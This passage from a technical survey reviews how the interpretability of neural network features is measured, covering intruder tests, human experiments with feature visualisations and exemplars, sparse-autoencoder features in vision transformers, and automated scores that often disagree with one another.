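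Musil and Mareček multiplied the values of two components and listed the words with the highest products. Multiplying the sound and animal components gave "growl", "barking" and "purr", none of which was among the top 15 words of either component. Moderately high values therefore seem to carry meaning too, at least in these hand-picked examples.

Paulo and Belrose provide more systematic evidence by measuring accuracy in each activation decile. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest, but still clearly above chance. For the most coherent features, it stayed above 75 per cent in every decile.

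A further experiment tested whether weak and strong activations of a feature mean the same thing. All five snippets now activated the feature, and the intruder differed only in strength. If the feature recorded only whether one concept was present, Llama 3.1 70b should have identified the intruder about 20 per cent of the time. It did so 51 per cent of the time when four snippets came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest, but only about 13 per cent of the time with four weak snippets and a strong intruder, possibly because the strong snippet shows the concept most clearly and the model rejects a weak one instead. For many features, a name that fits the strongest examples may not fit the weak ones.

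The choice of intruder matters as much as the choice of top items. "Glacier" is easy to spot among instruments whether the dimension stands for instruments, classical music, wooden objects or nouns that often follow "play the". To distinguish these meanings, the test needs intruders closer to the top words, such as "drum" or "orchestra", if they score low on the dimension. In a real item from Faruqui and colleagues, the intruder "identity" appears among "naval", "industrial", "technological" and "marine". A judge could solve it by noticing that "identity" is the only word that can't be an adjective, without finding any shared subject. The random inactive snippets used for sparse features have the same drawback, because they rarely resemble the snippets that activate the feature.

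A judge can also fail the test when the component is consistent. For example, a judge who sees "Beckham", "Bowie", "Cameron", "Letterman" and "Clinton" may not think of the first name David. Prouteau and colleagues removed most names from their test because such items depend on general knowledge.

Even a coherent dimension may reflect the method that found it. Prouteau and colleagues trained SPINE ten times on the same text and found that usually more than 80 per cent of a word's nearest neighbours changed from one run to the next, so a group of words found in one run may be absent from another. The dimensions found by independent component analysis (ICA) seem more stable. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA separately to embeddings of seven languages and found many matching axes, including ones for first names and for ships and the sea. The matching axes are therefore unlikely to be accidents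 of a single training run.

A network may not use the axes that pass an intruder test, because rotating the vectors to other axes leaves their dot products unchanged. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the choice of axes affected performance only when they discarded information. They kept the ten largest values of each word vector, set the rest to zero, and tested analogies such as the one between countries and their capitals. Accuracy was 37 per cent with independent components and 13 per cent with PCA axes, compared with 54 per cent for either when they kept all 300 values. A few independent components therefore hold much of the information about a word, but a network could use that information equally well along other axes. Testing whether a network relies on a concept requires an intervention, such as switching off features in Sparse CLIP.

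## Human experiments with images

An intruder test can show whether the exemplars of a direction belong together, but not whether a synthesised image has predictive value, meaning that it helps people predict how the direction will respond to a new photograph. Researchers have mostly studied predictive value with a *forced-choice test*. A person sees an explanation of a unit, such as its synthesised images or its exemplars. The person then sees two new photographs, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly, and has to pick the strong one.

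Guessing would score 50 per cent on average, so a score of 82 per cent overstates how often people knew the answer. If people either know the answer or guess, they knew it in 64 per cent of the trials and guessed correctly in half of the other 36 per cent.

### Synthesised images against exemplars

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) used this test on units in Inception-V1. One side of the screen showed nine reference images that activate the unit strongly, and the other showed nine that activate it as little as possible. The reference images were either all photographs or all synthesised with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues. The two photographs to choose between came from the extremes of the unit's activation range, because the researchers wanted to know how well people could do under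 the best conditions.

In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with synthesised images and 92 per cent with exemplars, and performed close to chance without reference images. With exemplars they were also more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The result surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included the exemplars only as a baseline.

In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was larger, at 72 versus 91 per cent. People familiar with such networks did no better than lay participants. It also made little difference whether the researchers picked units that looked especially interpretable or drew them at random. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, their scores fell to about 64 per cent with a synthesised image and 73 per cent with a photograph.

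Participants choose between photographs, which might favour exemplars because they are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues defend using photographs because people mainly want to explain how networks respond to natural images. A more serious problem is that participants can choose correctly without knowing what causes the response. If a unit responds to beaks but all its exemplars contain grass, a participant can choose correctly by picking the photograph with grass.

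### Covering part of a photograph

Optimisation is supposed to separate the features that activate a unit from those that merely appear alongside them, so a fairer test of synthesised images would require people to tell the two apart. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square over a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. If the photograph shows a bird on grass, knowing that birds often stand on grass does not help, because both copies show the same scene. Participants have to know which part of the scene the unit responds to, such as the beak.

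Five groups of 50 crowd workers did this task with different reference images. Together with repeated runs by two of the researchers and some attention checks, this gave 7,350 trials. The group that saw feature visualisations was right 67 per cent of the time, and the group that saw no reference images 60 per cent. Three other kinds of reference did about as well as feature visualisations, at 66 to 67 per cent:

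- exemplars
- a mixture of exemplars and synthesised images
- exemplars with everything blurred except the most important patch

All four groups with reference images did significantly better than the group without them, but the four did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that synthesised images convey causes better than photographs do.

The 60 per cent is what people can score from the photograph alone. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object more visible would score about 63 per cent, as would always choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform area. Careless crowd workers probably don't explain why the references helped so little, because the two researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher. The task may be too coarse, because a square of fixed size can cover both the beak and the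 eye, and then knowing which one matters doesn't help.

Fel and colleagues used this covering task to test MACO, and Görgün and colleagues used it to test VITAL. Newer methods got better results in these studies, which suggests that the 2017 pictures were part of the problem.

### Nine networks

Both experiments used a single, fairly old network. Newer networks might be expected to have clearer units, because larger networks have more units and so less need to store several features in each, and networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by using the original forced-choice task to compare nine networks with between 6.8 and 89 million parameters, some trained on about one million images and others on 400 million. They tested about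 84 randomly chosen units per network, each with 30 people, and analysed 76,000 responses.

With exemplars, people scored around 80 per cent for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. They scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on the oldest, Inception-V1. More accurate classifiers did not have more interpretable units either.

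Exemplars again helped more than synthesised images for every network on which the researchers tried both. Synthesised images worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, as one would expect if such training removes some of the noise patterns that an optimiser exploits. The comparison leaves out the vision transformers because Zimmermann and colleagues knew of no well-justified way to synthesise images for them.

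Participants scored 80 per cent only when the choices were very easy. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme photographs, taken from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Scores with exemplars dropped sharply, and scores with synthesised images fell almost to chance. This is consistent with the proofs by Geirhos and colleagues. Most photographs activate a unit far less than those at the 99th percentile, so the easy test is weak evidence of whether people can predict a unit's ordinary behaviour.

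These experiments are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all roughly 7,000 units in Inception-V1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, which is one reason automated versions of the test exist.

### Getting the right answer by elimination

In the original task, a participant may choose correctly without learning anything from the strongly activating images. Suppose the weakly activating images show corn, and so does one of the two new photographs. The participant can then choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

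Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how well people do without informative strongly activating references. For two networks from the 2023 comparison, they replaced each unit's strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of its ranking, around place 25,000 out of 50,000, and kept the weakly activating ones. The new references contain almost no information about what activates the unit, so anyone relying on them should score 50 per cent, which is chance. People scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, both significantly above chance.

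The benefit of elimination thus differs between networks, which makes their original scores hard to compare:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in percentage points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues subtract the second row from the first and conclude that the ranking reverses, but this depends on the choice of correction. If we instead divide each network's gain over its baseline by the largest gain possible, which is 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32, the two networks are practically tied. Under either correction, ResNet-50's original three-point lead is not evidence that its units are clearer.

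The earlier results still have some value after the control experiment, because knowing what fails to activate a unit helps predict its responses, even if it doesn't reveal what the unit stands for. Three participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues said that the weakly activating images had been important for their decisions. Participants may find it easier to rule out options with photographs than with synthesised images. This could explain some of the exemplars' lead but not all of it, because exemplars also did better when participants saw no weakly activating images.

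### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks that don't ask participants to choose between a pair of images. They tested sparse features instead of single units, using a TopK SAE trained on the final representation of each of six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on labelled images. The other four are *foundation models*, which are trained on very large collections for reuse in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with captions.

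They trained the SAEs on the vectors for single image patches. Like the token features of Clavié and colleagues, these features may therefore include information that an embedding of the whole image loses.

To choose comparable features, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's representation. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, the same for every model, they selected the three features that mattered most to the classifier's prediction. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per model, about 5,900 in total. A pilot had suggested that testing more features makes a model's average reliable sooner than testing each feature more often. Most features therefore received only a few responses, enough to compare models but not to judge a particular feature.

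Every participant saw an explanation made up of an image synthesised with MACO, nine exemplars, and a heatmap for each exemplar showing where the feature is active. A method called RISE produces the heatmaps by hiding random parts of an image and recording how the activation changes. Each participant then did one of two tasks.

In the first task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Colin and colleagues call the resulting score *localisability*. They computed a heatmap for the new photograph and found p, the share of its pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one. They also found p_μ, the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

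s = 0.5 × p / p_μ, if p is less than p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

Suppose 70 per cent of the pixels are below the average value, so p_μ is 0.7. A click on a pixel with a higher value than 94 per cent of the image's pixels scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 / 0.3 = 0.9. A click on a pixel at the 35th percentile scores 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.25. A click on a pixel of exactly average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance.

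Random clicking would score 0.40 on average in this example, not 0.5, because 70 per cent of clicks would land below the average value and score 0.25 on average, while the other 30 per cent would average 0.75. If the activation were confined to a smaller area, so that 90 per cent of the pixels were below average, random clicking would score 0.30. The score expected from chance therefore varies between features, and the scale somewhat understates performance on features with a small active area.

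In the second task, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues had no correct description to compare with, so they used two substitute measures. *Plausibility* is the average CLIP cosine similarity between the description and small crops around the most active point of each exemplar. Descriptions matched with crops from other features average 0.19, which serves as the chance level. *Agreement* is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a text encoder. If three people write "wheel", "round tyre" and "car wheel", agreement is high, although all three could be wrong.

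### Scores for six models

The researchers recruited about 440 people online and analysed roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their quality checks. The table gives each model's median scores, except that confidence is an average. Localisability is on a scale from 0 to 100. Its second column uses the same clicks but a different method, HSIC, to compute the heatmaps:

| Model | Localisability (RISE) | Localisability (HSIC) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
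|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B is the fair comparison for the four foundation models because it is about the same size. It did better than all of them on localisability, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility scores can only vary within a narrow range, so the differences are larger than they look. SigLIP's descriptions score about a quarter lower than ViT-B's when both are measured from the chance level of 0.19.

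The size of the gap depends on the method used to make the heatmaps, which only estimate where a feature is active. With RISE, ViT-B leads DINOv3 by 6.4 points. With HSIC, the lead is 1.4 points, and DINOv3 and CLIP both overtake ViT-S. Colin and colleagues say that the broad order of the models is the same with both methods, which is true of ViT-B at the top and of DINOv2 and SigLIP at the bottom. There is weaker evidence that features from DINOv3 and CLIP are harder to localise than those from a supervised model.

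The click task may also have a shortcut. The features were selected because they help to classify the photograph, so many may be active on its main object. Someone who always clicked on that object could score well without looking at the explanation. A similar rule was right 63 per cent of the time in the 2021 covering task. Colin and colleagues report no control group that clicked without seeing an explanation, so it is unclear how much of each model's score comes from understanding the feature.

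Using CLIP to score descriptions could bias the results towards CLIP's own features. Colin and colleagues therefore rescored all the descriptions with six other image-text models. ViT-B stayed ahead of the four foundation models every time, and SigLIP stayed last even when SigLIP was used for scoring. CLIP's small lead over the two DINO models disappeared when the descriptions were scored with SigLIP, and CLIP fell well behind both when they were scored with BLIP. This bias therefore seems unlikely to explain ViT-B's lead over the foundation models, but it may affect the order among the foundation models.

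A poor SAE could also have distorted the comparison by making its model look uninterpretable. But SigLIP scored near the bottom even though its SAE reconstructed its vectors best. Colin and colleagues also trained a second SAE for each model from a different random start. Between 50 and 84 per cent of the original features had a reasonably close match in the second SAE. Counting only these features changed localisability by at most 3.3 points and left both supervised models ahead.

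The choice of features may have helped the supervised models in another way. The researchers selected features for their importance in predicting ImageNet classes, and the supervised models had learned to predict named classes. Features that matter to DINOv3 in other tasks, such as estimating depth, could be easier or harder to understand.

### Confidence without understanding

People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, although it came last on localisability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Across the six models, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30), which suggests that people can find a feature clear even when they have misunderstood it.

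Many smaller studies ask people for their opinion of an explanation. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026), which splits image-text embeddings into named concepts, reports three surveys of 21 to 23 people. Participants chose between two explanations of an image, selected the concepts that seemed relevant to it, or rated how well descriptions reflected its content. They could do all three by looking at the image, without predicting anything about the embedding. Good ratings show that the concepts suit the image, but the encoder could still be responding to something else.

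People may give a feature an apparently correct name and still be unable to predict its activations accurately. In a small survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, participants described two sparse features from an image encoder, then predicted how strongly parts of new photographs would activate them, on a scale from 0 to 2. Most people identified the features as "branches" and "water". The correlation between their predictions and the true activations averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and varied widely between people. Someone who knows that a feature responds to water may still not know whether it responds more to waves, reflections or a distant lake. The survey covered only two features, so it can't show how common this problem is.

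### Accuracy, locality and human similarity judgements

Colin and colleagues looked for model properties that correlate with interpretable features, starting with performance on three tasks: classifying images, dividing a scene into labelled regions, and deciding which patches belong to the same object. None of the nine correlations between performance on these tasks and localisability, plausibility and agreement was significant. They conclude that interpretability is largely independent of performance, with no trade-off between the two.

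Six models are too few to support this conclusion. In the test used, a correlation across six models must be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant. For classification and scene labelling, all six correlations were negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77, and a real trade-off of moderate strength could easily produce such figures. Correlations for the third task were close to zero. The results do show, as the 2023 study did, that better performance does not automatically bring more interpretable features.

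The strongest positive relationship was with *locality*, the degree to which a feature is active in a small part of the image. For a heatmap with n pixel values x, the measure is

H = (√n − Σ|x| / √Σx²) / (√n − 1)

With four pixels, the values (1, 1, 1, 1) give (2 − 4/2) / 1 = 0, (1, 1, 0, 0) give 0.59, and (1, 0, 0, 0) give (2 − 1) / 1 = 1. Average locality correlated at 0.91 with localisability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This is probably because people can identify a particular object or texture in a small active area more easily than they can guess what the parts of a large one have in common. The scoring formula does not explain the result, since it penalises features with small active areas more heavily.

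Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar relationship in 2023 and did not find one. Units whose activation peaked clearly in one place were not reliably easier to interpret, and neither were rarely active units. Both results can be right, because the earlier analysis compared individual units and the later one compared the averages of six models. Participants in the later study also saw heatmaps. Compact heatmaps are easier to read, so the correlation may partly reflect the quality of the explanation rather than the feature itself.

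DINOv3 was trained with an objective that encourages local features, and its localisability is 8.6 points higher than DINOv2's. Colin and colleagues take this as a hint that training for locality could make models more interpretable without making them less capable. The two models also differ in other ways, so testing the idea would require training the same model with and without that objective.

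More interpretable models also tended to agree more with people about broad categories. For instance, a model agrees with people if it places a buffalo closer to a spider than to grass. Agreement with THINGS, a data set of human judgements of which objects are similar, correlated at 0.84 to 0.85 with all three measures of interpretability. On a second data set of broad judgements, the correlations were weaker, at 0.60 to 0.71, and not significant. Interpretability showed no clear relationship with agreement on fine distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, or with the overlap between the image regions that people and models rely on.

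These findings are best treated as hypotheses. Colin and colleagues computed more than thirty correlations on the same six models, and a few would probably have been significant by chance. They also acknowledge that locality and agreement on broad categories may occur together, so six models are not enough to determine which one matters. Nearly all the models are the same size, so it is unclear whether larger ones would follow the same pattern.

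### How much the synthesised images contributed

Colin and colleagues always showed the MACO image, the exemplars and the heatmaps together, which was sensible for comparing models because it gave people the best available explanation of each feature. But the scores can't be credited to feature visualisation, because participants could have relied entirely on the exemplars and heatmaps. This is especially plausible because the instructions warned them that the computer-generated images "can look a little bizarre or unnatural".

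The earlier experiments offer only indirect evidence of what a synthesised image adds to exemplars. In the 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, the group that saw a mixture of both did no better than the groups that saw only one kind. That study used the 2017 method, units of a single network and a task in which reference images of any kind helped little. MACO images of sparse features might add more, for example by showing that a feature responds to a texture when all its exemplars show dogs. A direct test would give one group the exemplars and heatmaps, give another the same plus the MACO image, and compare how accurately they click. A third group, given no explanation, would show how well people do by just clicking on the main object.

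## Automated scores and whether they agree

Human experiments are too expensive for testing every feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so researchers have written programs that score features automatically. Some compare a feature with existing human labels, some compare the inputs that activate it with each other, and some test how well a written description predicts its activations. Others score a whole embedding by which parts of an image it is sensitive to. If all these scores measured legibility, they should usually agree on which SAEs are legible, but Chiaburu and colleagues compared several in September 2026 and found that the scores mostly disagreed.

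### Matching features to existing labels

Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, proposed a score to replace the intruder test for word embeddings. They sorted about 6,500 words into 110 categories, such as cooking and geography. If a category has n words, a dimension's score for it is

100 × (category words among the dimension's top λn words) / n

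With the recommended λ = 5, the program looks at a number of top-ranked words equal to five times the category's size. If the category has 40 instruments, it looks at the 200 highest-ranked words, and if 10 of them are instruments, the score is 25, because it found 25% of the category. The program does the same for the lowest-ranked words, keeps each dimension's best score over all categories, and averages these scores over the dimensions.

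GloVe vectors scored 12.0 and vectors of random numbers scored 5.1. For a category of average size, 91 words, the program checks 455 words out of a vocabulary of 50,000, which should contain about 0.9 per cent of the category by chance. The random score is much higher than that because the program keeps the best of 220 results for each dimension, from 110 categories at each of its two ends.

The score also depends on the list of categories. A dimension for famous people called David would score low unless the list included that category. GloVe scored only 8.4 when Şenel and colleagues used 30 categories instead of 110.

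Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, apply the same idea to images. They use bird photographs in which people have marked attributes, such as a spotted breast, and everyday scenes with labelled objects. They count a feature as present whenever its activation is above zero, then compare it with an attribute using

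F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Precision* is the share of feature-activating photographs that have the attribute, and *recall* is the share of photographs with the attribute that activate the feature. Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly, and the feature is active on 80 photographs, 60 of which show one. Precision is then 0.75, recall is 0.6, and F1 is 0.67.

An SAE may split one attribute over several features, so Klotz and colleagues also build small groups of features. They pick the best single feature, set aside the photographs it accounts for, and look for the feature that best matches the rest. If a second feature is active on 40 other photographs, 30 of which show a striped belly, the pair has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.82. Groups of up to three features consistently matched the attributes better than single features did.

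The final score averages over attributes, whereas the 2017 score averages over dimensions. Features that match no attribute therefore don't lower the final score, so an SAE that matches every attribute well can score highly even if it contains thousands of features that nobody understands.

A good match can also be a coincidence of the data. If spotted birds are usually photographed in trees, a feature for branches will match "spotted breast". Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to edit photographs so that only one attribute changed, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one. They then checked whether the matched features responded:

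score = (average change in the features for the added attribute) − (average change in the features for the removed attribute)

For each pair of images, the change is 1 if the matched group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in 100 pairs the "spotted" group switches on 50 times and off 5 times, while the "solid" group switches on 10 times and off 40 times. The average changes are 0.45 and −0.30, so the score is 0.45 − (−0.30) = 0.75.

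The two measures sometimes disagreed. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings of birds, the match with the labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, SAEs that matched the labels better did not generally respond better to the edits. This disagreement is consistent with some of the matches being coincidences, because a larger dictionary has more features that happen to occur together with an attribute.

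Labels can also describe where a feature is active. Network Dissection, an older method, compares the active region of each image with outlines that people have drawn around objects and parts. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) use it to name directions, but they warn that limited annotations may put directions found without labels at a disadvantage.

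### Comparing the inputs that activate a feature

The *monosemanticity score* doesn't need labels. It asks whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other according to a second encoder. Chiaburu and colleagues write it as

MS = Σ aᵢ aⱼ sᵢⱼ / (n(n − 1))

The sum is over all ordered pairs of different images i and j. Here aᵢ is the feature's activation on image i, scaled between 0 and 1, and sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of images i and j.

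In this form, the score depends heavily on how often the feature is active, because the divisor counts every pair of images. Suppose a feature is fully active on only 10 of 1,000 photographs, and every pair of those ten has a similarity of 1. The 90 ordered pairs contribute 90 to the sum, the divisor is 999,000, and the score is 0.00009. A feature that is fully active on all 1,000 photographs scores their average similarity, which might be 0.1. That is about a thousand times higher, even though the first feature is perfectly consistent. Dividing by the sum of the weights aᵢaⱼ instead would give 1 for the consistent feature and 0.1 for the other.

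In 2024 Zimmermann and colleagues automated the forced-choice test in a similar way, with a model of visual similarity in place of the participant. In outline, the program computes for each of the two new photographs

(similarity to the strongly activating references) − (similarity to the weakly activating references)

and prefers the photograph with the higher value. If one photograph has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 and the other has 0.4 and 0.45, the program prefers the first, because 0.3 is more than −0.05. The second term lets the program succeed by elimination, as people can in the original test.

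Both scores rely on the similarity model to capture what the feature responds to. If a feature responds to shiny surfaces, its top images might include a car, a spoon and a wet road. A person may see the connection, but an encoder that groups images by object will give them a low similarity.

### Predicting activations from a description

Bills and colleagues introduced the *auto-interpretability score* for language models in 2023 to test descriptions of features. A language model uses a description to predict how strongly each token of a new text will activate the feature, and the score is high if these predictions correlate with the true activations.

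Images have no words to which the language model could assign activations. Chiaburu and colleagues deal with this in five steps:

1. Train an SAE on the embeddings of image patches.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model describe each square.
3. Find the ten images that activate a feature most. For five of them, show a language model the captions together with the feature's activation in each square, on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask it for the common concept.
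4. Give a language model this concept and the captions of ten other images, the remaining five top images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in each square.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

Predictions can get a perfect score without matching the size of the true activations. If the true activations of four squares are 5, 5, 1 and 1, predicting 9, 9, 0 and 0 gives a correlation of 1.

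Shuffling the captions among the squares, to test whether the captions carry information, lowered the average score for one SAE from 0.354 to −0.014. Scores also depended on the language model. For the same SAE, six models of different sizes gave scores between 0.20 and 0.35.

One of their examples shows how a description can score well and still be doubtful. The language model described a feature as responding to green vegetation, and the description had a correlation of 0.76. But in the data the model used to infer this concept, a square of blue and white sky had an activation of 6, the same as a leaf and higher than the 5 for a grassy field. The feature may instead respond to whatever surrounds the bird. In photographs of birds, "vegetation" and "background" often lead to the same predictions, so the test can hardly distinguish them.

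The survey on the "branches" and "water" features tested the score against human judgement. Of the 21 participants, 16 gave usable answers. The language model, which had read only captions, predicted the activations of both features better than the average participant, who had seen the images. Its correlations were 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water.

Chiaburu and colleagues also computed a score for each image. Across 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). They left out six other images that did not activate the feature, because a correlation can't be calculated for them. The model correctly predicted no activation for four of these.

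This result suggests that images that were hard for people were also hard for the model, though the interval is wide enough to include a very weak relationship. But the score is supposed to rank features and SAEs, and two features are too few to test whether it ranks them as people would. Paulo and Belrose's comparison for the intruder test used 56 features and is a better example of how to check this.

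### Scoring an embedding by what it is sensitive to

The scores above need either single features or names for those features. *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari, 2022) scores a whole embedding without labels, descriptions or a task. For each entry of the embedding, the method uses gradients to map the image positions to which the entry is most sensitive. It then combines these maps into one map A, scaled between 0 and 1.

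Their *noise score* compares the map for a real image x with the map for an image of random pixels:

noise score = average over positions of |A(x) − A(random pixels)|

If the two maps have values (1, 0.8, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4) at four positions, the score is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.4. A higher score is supposed to mean that the embedding captures more of the image's meaningful content.

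To test this, Bertolini and colleagues took a trained image classifier, ResNet18, and replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random ones. Ranking the networks by noise score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by classification accuracy (rank correlation 0.91). However, the comparison covered only twelve networks, including the intact one and a completely random one, and nine of the twelve were right less than 5 per cent of the time. The test therefore mainly shows that the score separates working networks from broken ones.

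A second score, the *variance score*, measures how much the maps of different entries differ. At each position, the program computes the variance across entries, then averages over positions. Because the maps lie between 0 and 1, the score can't exceed 0.25. Bertolini and colleagues use it as a sign of disentanglement, reasoning that independent entries should respond to different parts of the image. ResNet18 and another classifier, Inception V3, came close to the maximum after training, but also with random weights.

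Neither score shows whether a person can understand an entry. Two entries can respond to different parts of a photograph even if nobody can say what either detects. The noise score measures how much an embedding captures, which is closer to what a classifier's accuracy measures than to legibility.

### Comparing 27 sparse autoencoders

Chiaburu and colleagues combined three kinds of SAE with three encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, ViT) and three data sets. One data set contains only birds, and the other two, a 100-class subset of ImageNet and Caltech 101, contain many kinds of objects. Each of the 27 resulting SAEs has 12,288 features. The auto-interpretability score is an average over up to 200 of the most active features.

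Besides the monosemanticity and auto-interpretability scores, they computed several measures that use only the SAE and the embeddings:

- R² measures how accurately the SAE rebuilds the embeddings, with 1 for a perfect reconstruction.
- *Coherence* is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. A value of 1 means that the dictionary contains a duplicate.
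- The *out-of-distribution score* (OOD) measures how far the directions are from real embeddings. For each direction, the program finds the most similar patch embedding, and the score is 1 minus the average of these similarities.
- *Connectivity* is the share of feature pairs that are active in the same image at least once.

The table shows averages over the nine SAEs of each kind:

| SAE | Features active per patch | R² | Coherence | Monosemanticity | Auto-interpretability |
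|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | about 6,150 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | about 2,440 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | about 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

A matching pursuit SAE picks the direction that best fits the embedding, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder, 100 times in this comparison. All three kinds of SAE rebuild the embeddings about equally well, but matching pursuit ranks last on the monosemanticity score and first on the auto-interpretability score.

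Chiaburu and colleagues count a correlation as high if it is above 0.6 or below −0.6. By that standard, neither the monosemanticity score nor the auto-interpretability score correlated highly with any other measure. Their 27 published rows give the following correlations with the auto-interpretability score:

| Measure | Correlation with auto-interpretability |
|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | −0.33 |
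| R² | 0.22 |
| Share of features active | −0.18 |
| Coherence | −0.16 |
| Out-of-distribution score | 0.04 |

Connectivity could hardly have correlated with anything, because it was exactly 1 for 23 of the 27 SAEs.

Three pairs of measures did correlate strongly. Across the same rows, the share of active features correlates at −0.91 with coherence and 0.79 with the out-of-distribution score, while coherence and the out-of-distribution score correlate at −0.86. The theory behind SAEs suggests that sparse codes and nearly perpendicular directions should go together, but the −0.91 correlation means that the SAEs with the fewest active features had the most similar directions.

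These three correlations have less evidence behind them than 27 rows would normally provide. The share of active features barely varies within each kind of SAE, so any correlation with sparsity is close to a comparison of three points. The three kinds also differ in how they were trained, and any of those differences could explain the correlations.

The SAEs are also unusual. The first two kinds use thousands of active features to describe a ViT or SigLIP patch embedding of 768 numbers, whereas the text SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues used between 16 and 128. Only the matching pursuit SAEs are sparse in the usual sense, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the scores would agree on SAEs that all have few active features.

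### Why two scores can disagree

Two scores may disagree because they measure different properties. Coherence depends only on the two most similar directions out of 12,288, so a single duplicate gives the worst possible value even if every feature is easy to understand. There is no reason to expect it to correlate with a score based on descriptions. The monosemanticity and auto-interpretability scores are closer in purpose, but they also differ. For example, a feature for shiny surfaces could be easy to describe and predict even if an encoder gives its top images very different embeddings.

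Random error can also hide a real relationship. If each score has a known reliability, meaning its correlation with a repetition of itself, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

If two scores have a true correlation of 0.8 and each has a reliability of 0.5, their observed correlation would be only 0.4. A researcher can estimate the reliabilities by scoring the same features again with new images and a different random seed. Random error is probably not the main problem in this comparison, because each auto-interpretability score is an average over many features. Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects all the features in the same direction, such as captions that never mention texture.

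The third possibility is that a score uses a bad reference, and the monosemanticity scores show signs of this. Chiaburu and colleagues measured image similarity with ViT for the SAEs trained on DINOv2, with SigLIP for those trained on ViT, and with DINOv2 for those trained on SigLIP. In all nine combinations of SAE and data set, the ViT features scored highest, then the DINOv2 features, then the SigLIP features. ViT may have the most consistent features, but the ranking could equally arise because SigLIP, the reference for ViT, gives all pairs of images higher similarities. The bird photographs also produced the highest score for every SAE and encoder, probably in part because all birds look somewhat alike.

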